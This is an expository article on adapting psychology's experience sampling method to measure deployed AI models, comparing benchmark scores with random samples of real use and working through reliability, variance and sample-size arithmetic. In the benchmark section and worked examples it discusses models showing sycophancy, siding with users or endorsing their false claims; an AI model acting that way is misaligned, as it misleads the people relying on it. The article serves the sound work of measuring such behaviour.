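# Measuring a deployed AI model's behaviour by repeated random sampling in real use

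## What a benchmark score and an experience sample each measure

A deployed AI model is one that a company has released for people to use, in a chat product or through an API (an interface through which other software sends the model text and receives its answers). Developers, customers and regulators want to know how such a model behaves, for example how often it gets facts wrong or agrees with a user who is mistaken. Much of the published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that researchers give to a model under set conditions and sum up in a score. Another approach is to repeatedly draw real interactions at random and count how often the behaviour occurs. Psychologists have studied people in a similar way since the 1970s with the experience sampling method (ESM), in which a device signals people at random times in daily life and they record what they are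 doing, thinking and feeling. Whether this method suits AI models depends on what a benchmark score and an experience sample each measure.

### A benchmark run

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran nine benchmarks on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Six of the nine test general ability, with questions on school mathematics, common sense and academic subjects. For these six, the team used a distilled set of 858 items instead of the full 28,659. The other three test social bias, reliability of knowledge, and sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking.

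The team gave the model each item in a new chat, with memory and chat history switched off. They also switched off web search and other tools where the product allowed it. A script then extracted the answer from the model's text, with a small language model as backup, and compared it with the answer key. Every system answered every item five times, and the accuracy score is the share of right answers averaged over the five runs. Many published scores are based on only one answer per item.

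One strength of this procedure is that all models face the same items, so no model gains from having drawn easier questions. Known answers also make the marking easy to do and to check. When the team reviewed 1,280 answers by hand, their readings matched the automatic extraction in 98.7 per cent of cases. The test's designer can also control difficulty and build comparisons that rarely occur in ordinary use. The sycophancy test, for example, pairs a person's account of a moral dispute with a rewritten version that reverses who was in the wrong. A model that sides with the narrator both times shows sycophancy, but almost no real user sends both versions.

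Psychologists judge a measurement by its reliability (how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree) and its validity (whether it measures what people take it to measure). Benchmarks do well on reliability. Through the API, two runs of the same item gave the same right-or-wrong result 96.9 per cent of the time. Validity is harder to achieve. When Wang and colleagues sent identical items through the chat products instead of the API, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average and agreement between runs dropped to 94.8 per cent. The systems' ranking also changed, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between the API and chat rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. On one common-sense test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it slightly in the chat product.

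The team could not confirm that the same model served both routes, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models. Another part probably comes from context, meaning everything the model has available when it answers: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, any stored memory of the user, files and tools. Adding publicly circulating system prompts to the API requests lowered the consistency of the answers to about the chat products' level but had almost no effect on the accuracy gap. The tested chats also excluded personal history, which most people's chats include.

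### An experience sampling study

ESM began at the University of Chicago in 1975, when Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and colleagues started giving people pagers like those hospitals used to call doctors. In the classic version, the pager goes off seven to ten times a day for a week. The researchers divide the waking day into blocks of 90 to 120 minutes and pick one random moment in each, so the signals cover the whole day but participants can't predict the next one. At each signal, the person fills in a form that takes about two minutes. It has open questions on where they are, who is with them, what they are doing and what is on their mind, followed by rating scales for mood, alertness, concentration and motivation. Most early studies threw out forms filled in more than 20 minutes late.

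By the end of the week each participant has completed several dozen forms. The researchers combine each person's forms to find that person's usual mood and how much it varies. They also group all participants' forms by situation to compare, for instance, how people feel alone and in company.

Phones have since replaced pagers, but the design has changed little. In *The Open Handbook of Experience Sampling Methodology*, Myin-Germeys and Kuppens (2022) give a typical example, in which 95 students carried palmtop computers for seven days. The device signalled once in each of ten equal blocks between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m., and each signal came with 23 questions, six of them about current emotions. The students answered 92 per cent of the signals, completing roughly 6,100 forms. That is a heavy schedule by current standards. In *Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From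 Design to Data Analysis*, Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues (2026) reviewed 162 recent studies and found a median of five signals a day for ten days. Signalling at a random moment within a set block was still the most common timing, used in 46.9 per cent of studies.

The founders of experience sampling were reacting against two habits of their field, one of which was the retrospective questionnaire. "Over the last month, how happy have you been?" requires people to remember and average a month of feelings, and they lean too heavily on their present mood and on the most intense moments. Time diaries have a similar weakness. People paged at random reported idling, which meant staring out of the window or standing about, at more than 5 per cent of signals, but the diaries used for comparison had no such category. *A Practical Guide to Experience-Sampling Procedures* (Conner Christensen,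 Feldman Barrett and colleagues, 2003) cautions that the answer to "How happy are you right now?" describes an episode, whereas the answer to "Are you a happy person?" describes someone's general beliefs about themselves, and that neither is more valid than the other.

The other target was the laboratory task, which isolates one piece of behaviour by removing its usual surroundings. But after years of observing children in everyday settings, the psychologist Roger Barker concluded that a child's situation predicted their behaviour better than their individual characteristics did.

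### Ecological validity

The laboratory task lacks ecological validity, which Myin-Germeys and Kuppens split into two parts. Representativeness is how closely a measurement resembles real life in content and experience. Generalisability is how well it predicts behaviour in real life. ESM is representative almost by design, but its generalisability has to be demonstrated, because a week of snapshots may cover the wrong moments or measure the wrong things.

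Much criticism of benchmarks concerns how closely they resemble real use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark validity, assessed whether people would really use a model in the way each benchmark tests. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recommends building evaluations upwards from "in-the-wild" data, which is a step towards sampling. But a test can predict real behaviour without resembling real use, and a benchmark's artificial items would not be a flaw if it did so. Realism alone therefore can't justify sampling real use. The samples also have to provide information about a model's behaviour that the benchmark gets wrong or leaves out.

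### From people to models

Each part of an ESM study has a plausible counterpart.

| Experience sampling of people | Proposed counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| The person | One version of a model |
| The waking hours of a normal week | Real interactions over a stated period |
| A signal at a random moment | A random draw from those interactions |
| The form | The recorded output, together with its context |
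| The person's own report | A grader's label |
| Forms pooled by person and by situation | The behaviour rate overall and by kind of context |

The grader is a person or, more often, another model that reads an output and labels whether it shows the behaviour being measured. The behaviour rate is the share of outputs, over a stated population of contexts and times, that show the behaviour.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model endorses a user's false claim, and draws 2,000 exchanges at random from a month of use. The model does this in 15 of the 1,500 exchanges about programming, or 1 per cent, and in 45 of the 500 requests for personal advice, or 9 per cent. The behaviour rate is 60 in 2,000, or 3 per cent. If a benchmark for the same fault has 100 programming items and 100 advice items, and the model behaves on them exactly as it does in use, the benchmark result will be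 5 per cent. Both figures are correct averages of the same behaviour. They differ because the benchmark weights situations as its designer chose, while the sample weights them by how often users bring them up. Both averages depend on the behavioural distribution, which is how the probability of the behaviour varies from one context to another. For most people, the separate rates of 1 and 9 per cent are more useful than either average.

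Researchers already use repetition to study models. A language model produces text by drawing each word or fragment of a word from a probability distribution, so a single answer is one draw among many possible ones. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) therefore proposes running a task many times and describing the model by the spread of its responses. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) similarly defines a model's personality as the mean and variance of its questionnaire results over repeated runs. Both approaches repeat a question that a researcher wrote. The part of ESM worth borrowing is its use of a fresh situation from ordinary life each time.

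The analogy is weakest on self-report. Myin-Germeys and Kuppens call self-report indispensable to ESM and contrast the method with observation from outside, which is what a grader does when reading a model's outputs. Researchers can put ESM-style questions to a model. *Don't Ask* (2026) asked models how happy they were "right now" and how interested they were in the conversation. But the central finding of *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is that what language models say about themselves is generic, which is a good reason to label what a model did and set aside its account of itself. Used this way, ESM's sampling plan still applies to models, but without access to inner experience.

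People and models differ in two other ways that affect the design. A person lives through one moment at a time, while a single model runs in millions of conversations at once, so a random draw has to choose among conversations as well as times. A conversation can also be repeated, unlike a moment in a person's life. In a replay, a developer takes a recorded conversation up to a user's message and has a model generate a new answer.

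Models are easier to study this way than people in some respects. Myin-Germeys and Kuppens's handbook describes an ideal ESM study as continuous monitoring that never interrupts participants or asks them questions. This isn't possible with people, so researchers signal them a few times a day instead. A developer's logs of model outputs come fairly close to the ideal. The developer still has to sample, because a person or a program must read and label each exchange and because the conversations are private, but it doesn't have to avoid tiring the model.

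This is an argument by analogy, and no published protocol appears to apply ESM to AI models by name. Research that combines the two usually uses AI to help run the method on people. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer for a related technique, in which participants carry a beeper that sounds at random times and later describe in detail what was in their mind at each beep. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) tests whether a small model can help decide which questions to ask a participant next, and when. OpenAI has done something close to applying ESM to a model, though not under that name, by measuring the rates of undesirable behaviours in its own de-identified production conversations and in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

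ESM researchers put little weight on any single two-minute form. They trust the pattern across dozens of forms from the same person, on the assumption that the person has habits. Does repetition also make measurements of a model valid? A random sample of ordinary use could also miss rare behaviour. Conner Christensen and colleagues advise researchers to consider the laboratory when they need control over the situation or worry about how often the event of interest occurs. That worry is acute for deployed models. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that they receive more inputs, and more varied ones, than any test contains, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release.

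## Why repetition makes experience sampling informative about people

A student's pager goes off, and she rates her happiness as 2 out of 7. She may be an unhappy person, but she may also be sitting in a dull lecture, have slept badly or have misread the scale. One rating can't separate these explanations, because the person, the situation and momentary noise all affect it.

Forty forms separate a student's usual level from momentary influences fairly well. Bad nights and careless marks push some ratings down and others up, so most of their effect cancels in the average. Because the signals are random, each kind of situation enters the average about as often as it occurs in her week. A single lecture has little effect, but if she spends most evenings alone, the average will reflect those evenings. The average therefore shows her usual level in the life she actually leads. This works only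 if she has a usual level and the errors change from one report to the next.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Psychologists calculate the benefit of repetition with the Spearman-Brown formula. It starts from r, the correlation between two single reports that the same people make at different random moments. If the people who are happier than others at one moment also tend to be happier than others at another, r is high. The formula then gives r_k, the correlation between two averages of k reports each:

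r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Lasting differences between people account for a share r of the variance in single reports (how widely the ratings spread), and everything that changes between moments accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging k reports from each person leaves the lasting part unchanged and divides the changing part by k. Lasting differences therefore make up r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the variance in the averages, which simplifies to the formula above.

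If r is 0.3, 40 reports give 12 / 12.7, or about 0.94. Most of the gain comes early, unless single reports are very weak guides:

| Correlation between single reports | 5 reports | 10 reports | 40 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The Chicago group that devised ESM tested whether people's average ratings were stable by correlating the averages from the two halves of each person's week. Across eight ratings, the median correlation was 0.74 for adults and 0.60 for adolescents. Twenty-eight of the adolescents took part for another week two years later. Their new averages correlated with the old ones, from 0.45 for how active they felt to 0.77 for how happy they were.

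In the same data, differences between people explained between a fifth and a third of the variance in single reports. Even with only 15 forms in each half of the week, the formula gives correlations of 0.79 to 0.88 from those shares. These are higher than the group found, probably because the formula assumes independent errors, and reports from the same few days aren't independent. A cold or an approaching exam affects a dozen forms in a row and, until it passes, looks like a lasting trait of the person.

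What people were doing explained only about 5 per cent of the variance. Situations could still matter more than this figure suggests, because an activity label such as "working" leaves out who people were with, where they were and what had happened an hour earlier. Differences between people explain a larger share of the variance in more recent data. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), they account for 48 to 58 per cent of the variance in momentary ratings of personality, but only 11 to 25 per cent of the variance in how people perceive their situations.

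The random signals also have to sample situations in proportion to how often they occur. The Chicago group's ranking of activities by how often they appeared on the forms correlated at 0.93 with rankings from time diaries. But a sample of 75 students reported more work in the second half of their week in the study than in the first. Many had started on a Thursday or Friday, so their first half contained more of the weekend, and random timing within each day did not correct for this.

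### The dispute over traits

Psychologists long argued about whether people have usual levels at all. In 1968 Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* reviewed studies that compared the same people's behaviour in different situations, including a large investigation of moral character from the 1920s. The correlations rarely exceeded 0.3 or 0.4. Mischel concluded that behaviour is too inconsistent for broad traits such as "honest" or "sociable" to describe people accurately.

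Some psychologists answered that a correlation of 0.4 is not small. Funder calculates in *The Person-Situation Debate* that a trait with this correlation predicts behaviour correctly about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Situations don't predict behaviour much better. When Funder and a colleague reanalysed famous experiments on obedience, attitude change and helping strangers, the situation's effects were equivalent to correlations of about 0.4 or less, and a later review put the typical effect in social psychology experiments at 0.21.

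Seymour Epstein's 1979 answer, which bears more directly on ESM, was that a trait is a broad tendency, so it can't be expected to predict a single act, and that earlier studies had measured behaviour on too few occasions. Krahé's *Personality and Social Psychology* describes the four studies Epstein ran to support this. In one of them, people recorded their emotions every day for a month. Ratings of pleasant emotions on the first day correlated at only 0.36 with ratings on the second, but averages over the odd days correlated at 0.88 with averages over the even days. Given a correlation of 0.36 between single days, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.89 between 15-day averages, which is almost exactly what Epstein found.

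Epstein found the same rise when peers recorded a person's impulsive and sociable behaviour for two weeks, and when the measures were concrete ones such as heart rate or borrowing a pencil from the tutor. But averaging did not make everyone stable. Krahé reports that, for pleasant emotions, the correlation within a single person ranged from 0.13 for the least consistent participant to 0.95 for the most consistent.

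Mischel and Philip Peake replied in 1982 that averaging shows stability over time but reveals much less consistency across situations. In their observations of students, repeated measurement of one conscientious act made that act more predictable, but students who were conscientious in one way weren't reliably conscientious in others. Two later reanalyses of their data found considerably more consistency, so the gap between stability and consistency depends partly on the statistical methods used.

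In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) tested both kinds of consistency with random samples of daily life. They gave 42 students watches that sounded at two random times a day for six weeks and collected 3,512 reports. They compared each student's average at work with the same student's average during recreation, with each average based on about 28 reports. They also estimated the correlation they would have got from one report in each situation by applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse.

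| Rating | Averages, work against recreation | Single reports, work against recreation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with life | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Negative mood | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Positive mood | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Productive | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Sociable | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These figures include a correction for measurement error. As Epstein's argument predicts, the pattern in the mood rows is very weak in single reports and strong in the averages. The last row shows that averaging can't create a pattern that isn't there. Students who felt sociable at work were no more likely than others to feel sociable during recreation, however many reports the researchers averaged.

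Sociability also shows that a measurement can be very reliable without describing a lasting feature of a person. Averages from odd and even days across the six weeks correlated at 0.96, but averages from the first three weeks and the last three correlated at only 0.34. So the students differed clearly in how sociable they felt during any stretch of the study, but many ranked differently by the second half. Shryock, Condon and Weston raise the same problem for emotion research in general in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*. It is unclear how much a person's average emotion reflects a stable difference between people and how much it reflects a passing state.

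### A trait as a distribution

William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that both sides were right about different things. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* describes ESM studies in which people rate their current behaviour on each of five broad traits, from 1 to 7. Each person's ratings on a trait form a distribution, which shows how often they acted at each level.

These distributions are wide. A typical person's ratings varied more between occasions than average ratings varied between people, and a person's extraversion fluctuated about as much as their happiness. Predicting what someone will do at a given moment therefore requires knowing about the situation, as Mischel said. But the centre of each distribution hardly moved. People's averages in one week typically correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another, and Fleeson concludes that traits are useful for describing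 how someone acts over longer periods.

On this view, a trait is the whole distribution, much like a model's behavioural distribution. The spread, as well as the average, can be characteristic of a person. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports week-to-week correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 for people's average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experience, and of 0.67 to 0.82 for how much those experiences varied.

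An average can hide much of how a person's behaviour varies between situations. Two people can have the same average talkativeness even though one is talkative with friends and silent with strangers, and the other is the reverse. *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* argues that such patterns are stable and distinctive, and that psychologists lost them by treating situations as noise. Epstein also warned that careless averaging can throw away information and even reduce reliability and validity. Researchers can avoid this loss by averaging within each kind of situation, but they then need enough reports from each.

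### Errors that every report shares

The Spearman-Brown formula counts anything that persists from report to report as part of the person. If someone never marks a rating above 5 because high marks feel boastful, this habit affects every form in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. The habit even raises the reliability, because it makes the person's reports more consistent with one another.

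Suppose again that single reports correlate at 0.3, but that only two thirds of the lasting variance comes from real differences in happiness and the rest from unrelated habits of using the scale. The average of forty reports still has a reliability of 0.94. Its correlation with a person's real happiness is 0.79, compared with 0.45 for a single report, and no number of reports could raise it above 0.82. An error that everyone makes to the same degree is even harder to notice. If all participants rate themselves one point too happy, every average is one point too high but the correlations don't change.

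Diener and Larsen looked for errors of this kind. They asked students to describe in detail how they felt when they marked a 2 or a 4, and had two raters judge how intense those feelings were. The students also placed the scale's numbers along a line of emotion words of known strength and took a test of the tendency to give socially desirable answers. Some students did use the numbers in characteristic ways, but shared answering habits accounted for little of the stability in this group. After the researchers adjusted for all these measures, the correlation between the two halves of the study fell only from 0.79 to 0.76 for positive mood and from 0.81 to 0.77 for negative mood.

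Other settings give people more reason to distort their answers. The Chicago group conceded that workers' reports about working would be suspect if an employer used ESM to study productivity, as would reports about private or illegal activities. Conner Christensen and colleagues say that the extent of the problem is still unknown, although the prevailing belief is that reports made in the moment are less open to self-flattery than questionnaires.

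### Evidence for validity

Reliable reports can still share the same errors, so ESM researchers also had to compare them with other measures. In one study, eight people wore heart-rate and movement monitors and rated at each signal how physically active they had been in the last three minutes. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with heart rate and at 0.36 with the movement readings. The strength of the relationship ranged from 0.16 in one person to 0.61 in another, so some people reported their activity much more accurately than others.

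Comparisons between groups also came out as expected. Women with bulimia spent 38 per cent of their waking time on food-related activities or thoughts, against 14 per cent for a comparison group. Among Dutch psychiatric patients, those with schizophrenia were thinking about what they were doing about half the time, compared with 75 per cent of the time for the other patients. These results support the method, but a crude measure could also have found differences this large.

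A study of 49 mothers of small children compared ESM with a conventional questionnaire on self-esteem. The mothers took the questionnaire once and also answered five related items at every signal for a week. The ESM items were highly reliable, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two halves of the week. Their correlation with the questionnaire was only 0.42, and it depended on who was present:

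| Company at the time of the signal | Correlation with the one-time questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Alone | 0.26 |
| Only children present | 0.36 |
| Other adults present | 0.50 |

The Chicago group took this to mean that the questionnaire measures the self-esteem people report in public. The result is the clearest early evidence that repeated sampling adds something a single test leaves out. It doesn't show that the ESM average is more accurate than the questionnaire, because nobody had an independent measure of the mothers' self-esteem.

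Later researchers used descriptions by people who know the participant as an independent standard. If averages of momentary reports are closer to what a person is really like, they should match those descriptions better than a general questionnaire does. In two experience-sampling studies, adding the averages to the questionnaire did not improve predictions of the descriptions. *Predicting More Behavior More of the Time*, which compares six ways of measuring traits in 88 people, likewise says there is little evidence so far that averaged momentary reports are closer to behaviour. The quality of the forms is also unsettled. *Psychometric evaluation of a Big Five personality state scale* tested daily personality scales on 1,041 people and found that the scales related sensibly to other measures but had low reliability and low correlations with an external criterion.

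Many reports from one source can therefore give a precise average without describing the person any better than a good questionnaire would. ESM has a more certain advantage for questions about situations, such as how the mothers' self-esteem changed depending on who they were with, because a general questionnaire doesn't record the situations.

### Missed signals

The argument for sampling at random moments also assumes that people answer at random moments. In the early Chicago studies, participants answered about 80 per cent of signals, from 73 per cent among blue-collar workers to 92 per cent among managers. High school students answered a median of 70 per cent. Conner Christensen and colleagues report an average of about 70 per cent for studies that signal more than eight times a day, and averages in their own laboratory ranged from 50 to 70 per cent.

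Some of these gaps are harmless. The most common cause in Chicago was a faulty pager, and these faults are unrelated to the owner's mood. But participants also left the pager at home, or missed signals because they were in church, in a swimming pool or in bed. If such moments differ from the rest, the average is biased. Suppose a nurse answers 80 per cent of signals and rates her stress at 3 on average, but would have given a 6 at the busy moments she missed. Her true average is 3.6. Conner Christensen and colleagues suggest lengthening a study to make up for missed signals. This restores the number of reports but doesn't reduce the bias, because the nurse will still miss signals when she is busy in the extra weeks.

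Late answers cause a similar problem. With paper forms, people can wait to answer until a convenient time, which may not be a typical one. Electronic devices record when each answer arrives, so researchers can at least see which signals went unanswered. Rare events need another approach, such as asking participants to report whenever the event happens.

Repeated sampling collects no data on people who never join a study. Only 12 per cent of the unskilled blue-collar workers whom the Chicago group approached volunteered, and half of those completed 30 forms or more. Among clerical workers and technicians, 75 per cent volunteered and finished. The averages for manual workers therefore came from a small and probably unusual minority, and sending each volunteer more signals could not have made that group more representative.

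### Effects of the method on the people studied

Repeated questioning may change the behaviour it is supposed to record. The Chicago group found little sign of this in average ratings, which were much the same in both halves of the week. But in the second half, adults' ratings varied less, and differences between people explained more of the variance.

The group concluded that participants had learned to use the scales more precisely. Another explanation is that they were giving their usual answer without much thought, which would make the reports look more reliable while they became less informative. But people who answer out of habit should also stop distinguishing between situations, and the share of variance explained by activities did not show a comparable decline.

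Participants mostly accepted the procedure. Ninety per cent of the American adults and 80 per cent of those in a German study said the reports captured their week well. Diener and Larsen's students said they thought about the alarm for a day or two, after which it caught them unawares. But 32 per cent of the Americans found the pager disruptive or annoying by the end of the week. For both adolescents and adults, the rating that changed most over the week was how free or constrained they felt. Both groups felt more constrained in the second half, and the researchers thought the pager was probably the reason.

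## What a sample of model behaviour estimates, and how many draws it needs

A developer can replay the same context many times to separate the variation in a model's behaviour that comes from changing situations from the variation that comes from momentary noise. Psychologists can't fully separate the two when a student's ratings vary over a week. Separating them lets the developer define what a sample of the model's behaviour estimates and calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be.

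### The target

Suppose a developer keeps the context fixed and has the model answer again and again. The share of answers that show the behaviour settles at some value p_c, the probability of the behaviour in context c. The behaviour rate R is the average of p_c over the contexts in use, with each context counted as often as it occurs:

R = Σ w_c p_c

Here w_c is context c's share of all outputs in the stated population and period. A benchmark's target has the same form but averages over the benchmark's own items, usually with equal weights.

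People who publish benchmark scores usually want to draw conclusions about more than the benchmark's own questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats those questions as a random draw from a "super-population" of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates for the wider set are more uncertain, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly across the wider set.

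Miller's super-population is a hypothetical pool of questions. Benchmark designers usually write or collect their questions rather than draw them at random from a pool. A month of logged conversations, however, is a real population, and a developer can draw from it with known probabilities. The usual error formulas therefore apply to that month without any assumption about a hypothetical pool. Extending the result to the next month requires assuming that both use and the model stay the same.

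Defining the population also means choosing whether to average over outputs or people. Suppose 10 people send a model 90 messages each and 100 others send one each. If the behaviour appears in 10 per cent of answers to the heavy users and never for the others, the rate is 9 per cent of outputs but only 0.9 per cent when averaged over people. A developer who wants to know how much bad output its model produces needs the rate per output, while the average over people is the right measure of what a typical user encounters.

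### The error of an estimate

Suppose a developer draws m contexts at random from real use and collects k answers in each. A single answer in context c shows the behaviour with probability p_c, so its variance is p_c(1 − p_c). Averaging k answers divides this variance by k. Let W, the within-context variance, be the average of p_c(1 − p_c) over all contexts.

The contexts differ too. Call the variance of p_c between contexts B. The average of k answers from one randomly drawn context then has variance B + W/k, and averaging over m independently drawn contexts divides the whole by m:

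variance = B/m + W/(mk)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. The estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95 per cent of the time.

The product mk is the total number of outputs. If the budget allows 1,000 outputs, W/(mk) is the same however the developer divides them among contexts, and only B/m can shrink. The best way to estimate a rate is therefore to use as many different contexts as possible and take one answer from each.

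The difference can be large. Suppose a model shows a behaviour half the time in 10 per cent of contexts and never in the rest, so R is 5 per cent. Then B is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225, and W is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025.

| Contexts | Answers in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 points |
| 500 | 2 | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 points |

With ten contexts, the standard error is almost as large as the rate. There is also a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten comes from the affected tenth, in which case the developer would read 1,000 outputs and conclude that the behaviour doesn't occur.

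Benchmark researchers have also found that adding questions reduces error more than repeating them. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that spent the budget on more questions and, once those ran out, on more wordings.

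### Sample sizes

With one answer per context, the variance simplifies to R(1 − R)/m. To estimate a rate of about 5 per cent to within 1 point, a developer needs roughly 1,800 outputs. Estimating it to within half a point takes four times as many, about 7,300. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of conversations, so a service with a billion needs about the same sample size as one with a million.

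Informal checks are much smaller than this. The researchers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) routinely looked at five to ten outputs to get a feel for what a model does with a prompt. A behaviour that occurs in 5 per cent of outputs will be absent from ten independent outputs 60 per cent of the time.

Detecting a change in a rate takes more outputs than measuring a single rate, because both of the estimates being compared contain error. If a new version of a model raises the rate of a behaviour from 5 to 6 per cent, separate random samples of about 8,200 outputs from each version are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise.

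Replay, in which the developer has both versions answer the same contexts, can reduce this number. Differences between contexts then add error to the comparison only to the extent that the versions respond differently to the same context. When they respond alike, most of the remaining error is chance variation in the answers, and repeated answers to the same context are almost as useful as new contexts.

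Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern in most of the tests examined. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If researchers simply compare the overall scores of two models that each solve about half the problems, the scores have to differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models on each problem and averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so it is an open question whether behaviours such as sycophancy follow the same pattern.

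### What one answer per context hides

The formula R(1 − R)/m contains neither B nor W, because for a behaviour that is either present or absent the two always add up to R(1 − R). A sample can therefore be planned without knowing B or W, but one answer per context cannot show how the behaviour is divided between contexts. A model that misbehaves 5 per cent of the time in every context and a model that misbehaves half the time in a tenth of contexts, and never in the rest, will both produce about 50 bad outputs in 1,000.

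For the model whose behaviour is concentrated in certain contexts, the developer can look for what those contexts have in common and perhaps fix it. Users who often bring up such contexts face a much higher risk than the average. The model whose behaviour is spread evenly has no such group of contexts to investigate.

If the affected contexts share an obvious feature, such as being requests for advice, sorting the outputs by that feature will show the concentration. Replay also works when nobody has guessed the feature, and it needs only 50 extra outputs. The developer takes the 50 contexts that produced a bad output and has the model answer each one again. Two or three of the new answers will be bad if the risk is the same in every context, and about 25 will be bad if it is concentrated.

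The developer can estimate B and W by replaying a random selection of all the contexts. Two answers to the same context disagree with probability 2p_c(1 − p_c), so half the overall disagreement rate estimates W. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found 96.9 per cent agreement when they repeated benchmark items through the API, which implies a W of about 0.016 for right and wrong answers. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, found that two small models worded almost every repeated answer differently at an ordinary setting, but only disagreement about the behaviour counts, and answers with different wording can still receive the same label.

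In a real example from NIST's *New Report*, which announces work by Keller and colleagues, a set of models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

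A replay has to use the model's real-use settings, including temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Miller advises against setting temperature to zero to remove noise, because this changes the behaviour being measured. If the model would misbehave 40 per cent of the time in some context, always taking the most likely answer could make the misbehaviour disappear from the results.

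### Many outputs from one user

The variance formula applies when the contexts are independent draws. Ten turns from one conversation aren't independent, because they share a user, a topic and usually most of their text. If a model agrees with a false claim at one turn, that agreement is part of its context at the next.

Survey statisticians call such a group a cluster and measure the loss of information with the design effect:

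design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of outputs from each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same cluster. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative. Suppose a sample has 1,000 outputs, ten from each of 100 users, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the sample is as informative as about 270 independent outputs. If the behaviour appears in 5 per cent of outputs, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 independent outputs.

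Repeated answers to one context also form a cluster, in which ρ is B/(B + W), the counterpart of r in the Spearman-Brown formula. In the worked case ρ is 0.47, so 100 answers in each of ten contexts give only about as much precision as 21 independent outputs.

Ignoring clusters makes results look more precise than they are. Several reading tests have multiple questions about each passage, and Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models with the passages as clusters. The standard error roughly tripled on one of these tests, DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but rose by only 10 per cent on another, RACE-H. It nearly doubled on a mathematics test that contains the same questions in several languages. The size of the correction is hard to guess in advance, but free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate it. Miller's method is based on whether pairs of outputs from the same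 cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, and it doesn't need clusters of equal size.

Requests in real use are clustered at several levels. For example, a company that builds a product on a model may send it millions of requests with the same system prompt. A fault triggered by that prompt will affect all of them, however many people use the product.

The simplest way to avoid clustering is to draw many users and take one output from each. But this counts a person who sent one message as much as a person who sent 90, so it estimates the average rate per user rather than the rate per output. To recover the rate per output, the developer has to weight each result by the number of outputs that user received. If a few users account for most of the traffic, the weighted estimate depends mainly on them and loses some of the precision gained by avoiding clustering.

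### How much models vary between runs

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) examined what scores based on a single try leave out. They tested 18 models on 544 text and picture questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, and all five solved every family within four tries. But when a family counted only if the model got every variant right on every try, their scores averaged 85.8 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4. Across all 18 models, the lenient family score was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the strict one.

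Four tries at each of a family's four questions make 16 answers. If each answer had an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong, only 61 per cent of families would be entirely right. The strict score is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. None of these percentages is a behaviour rate for ordinary use, because the team built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

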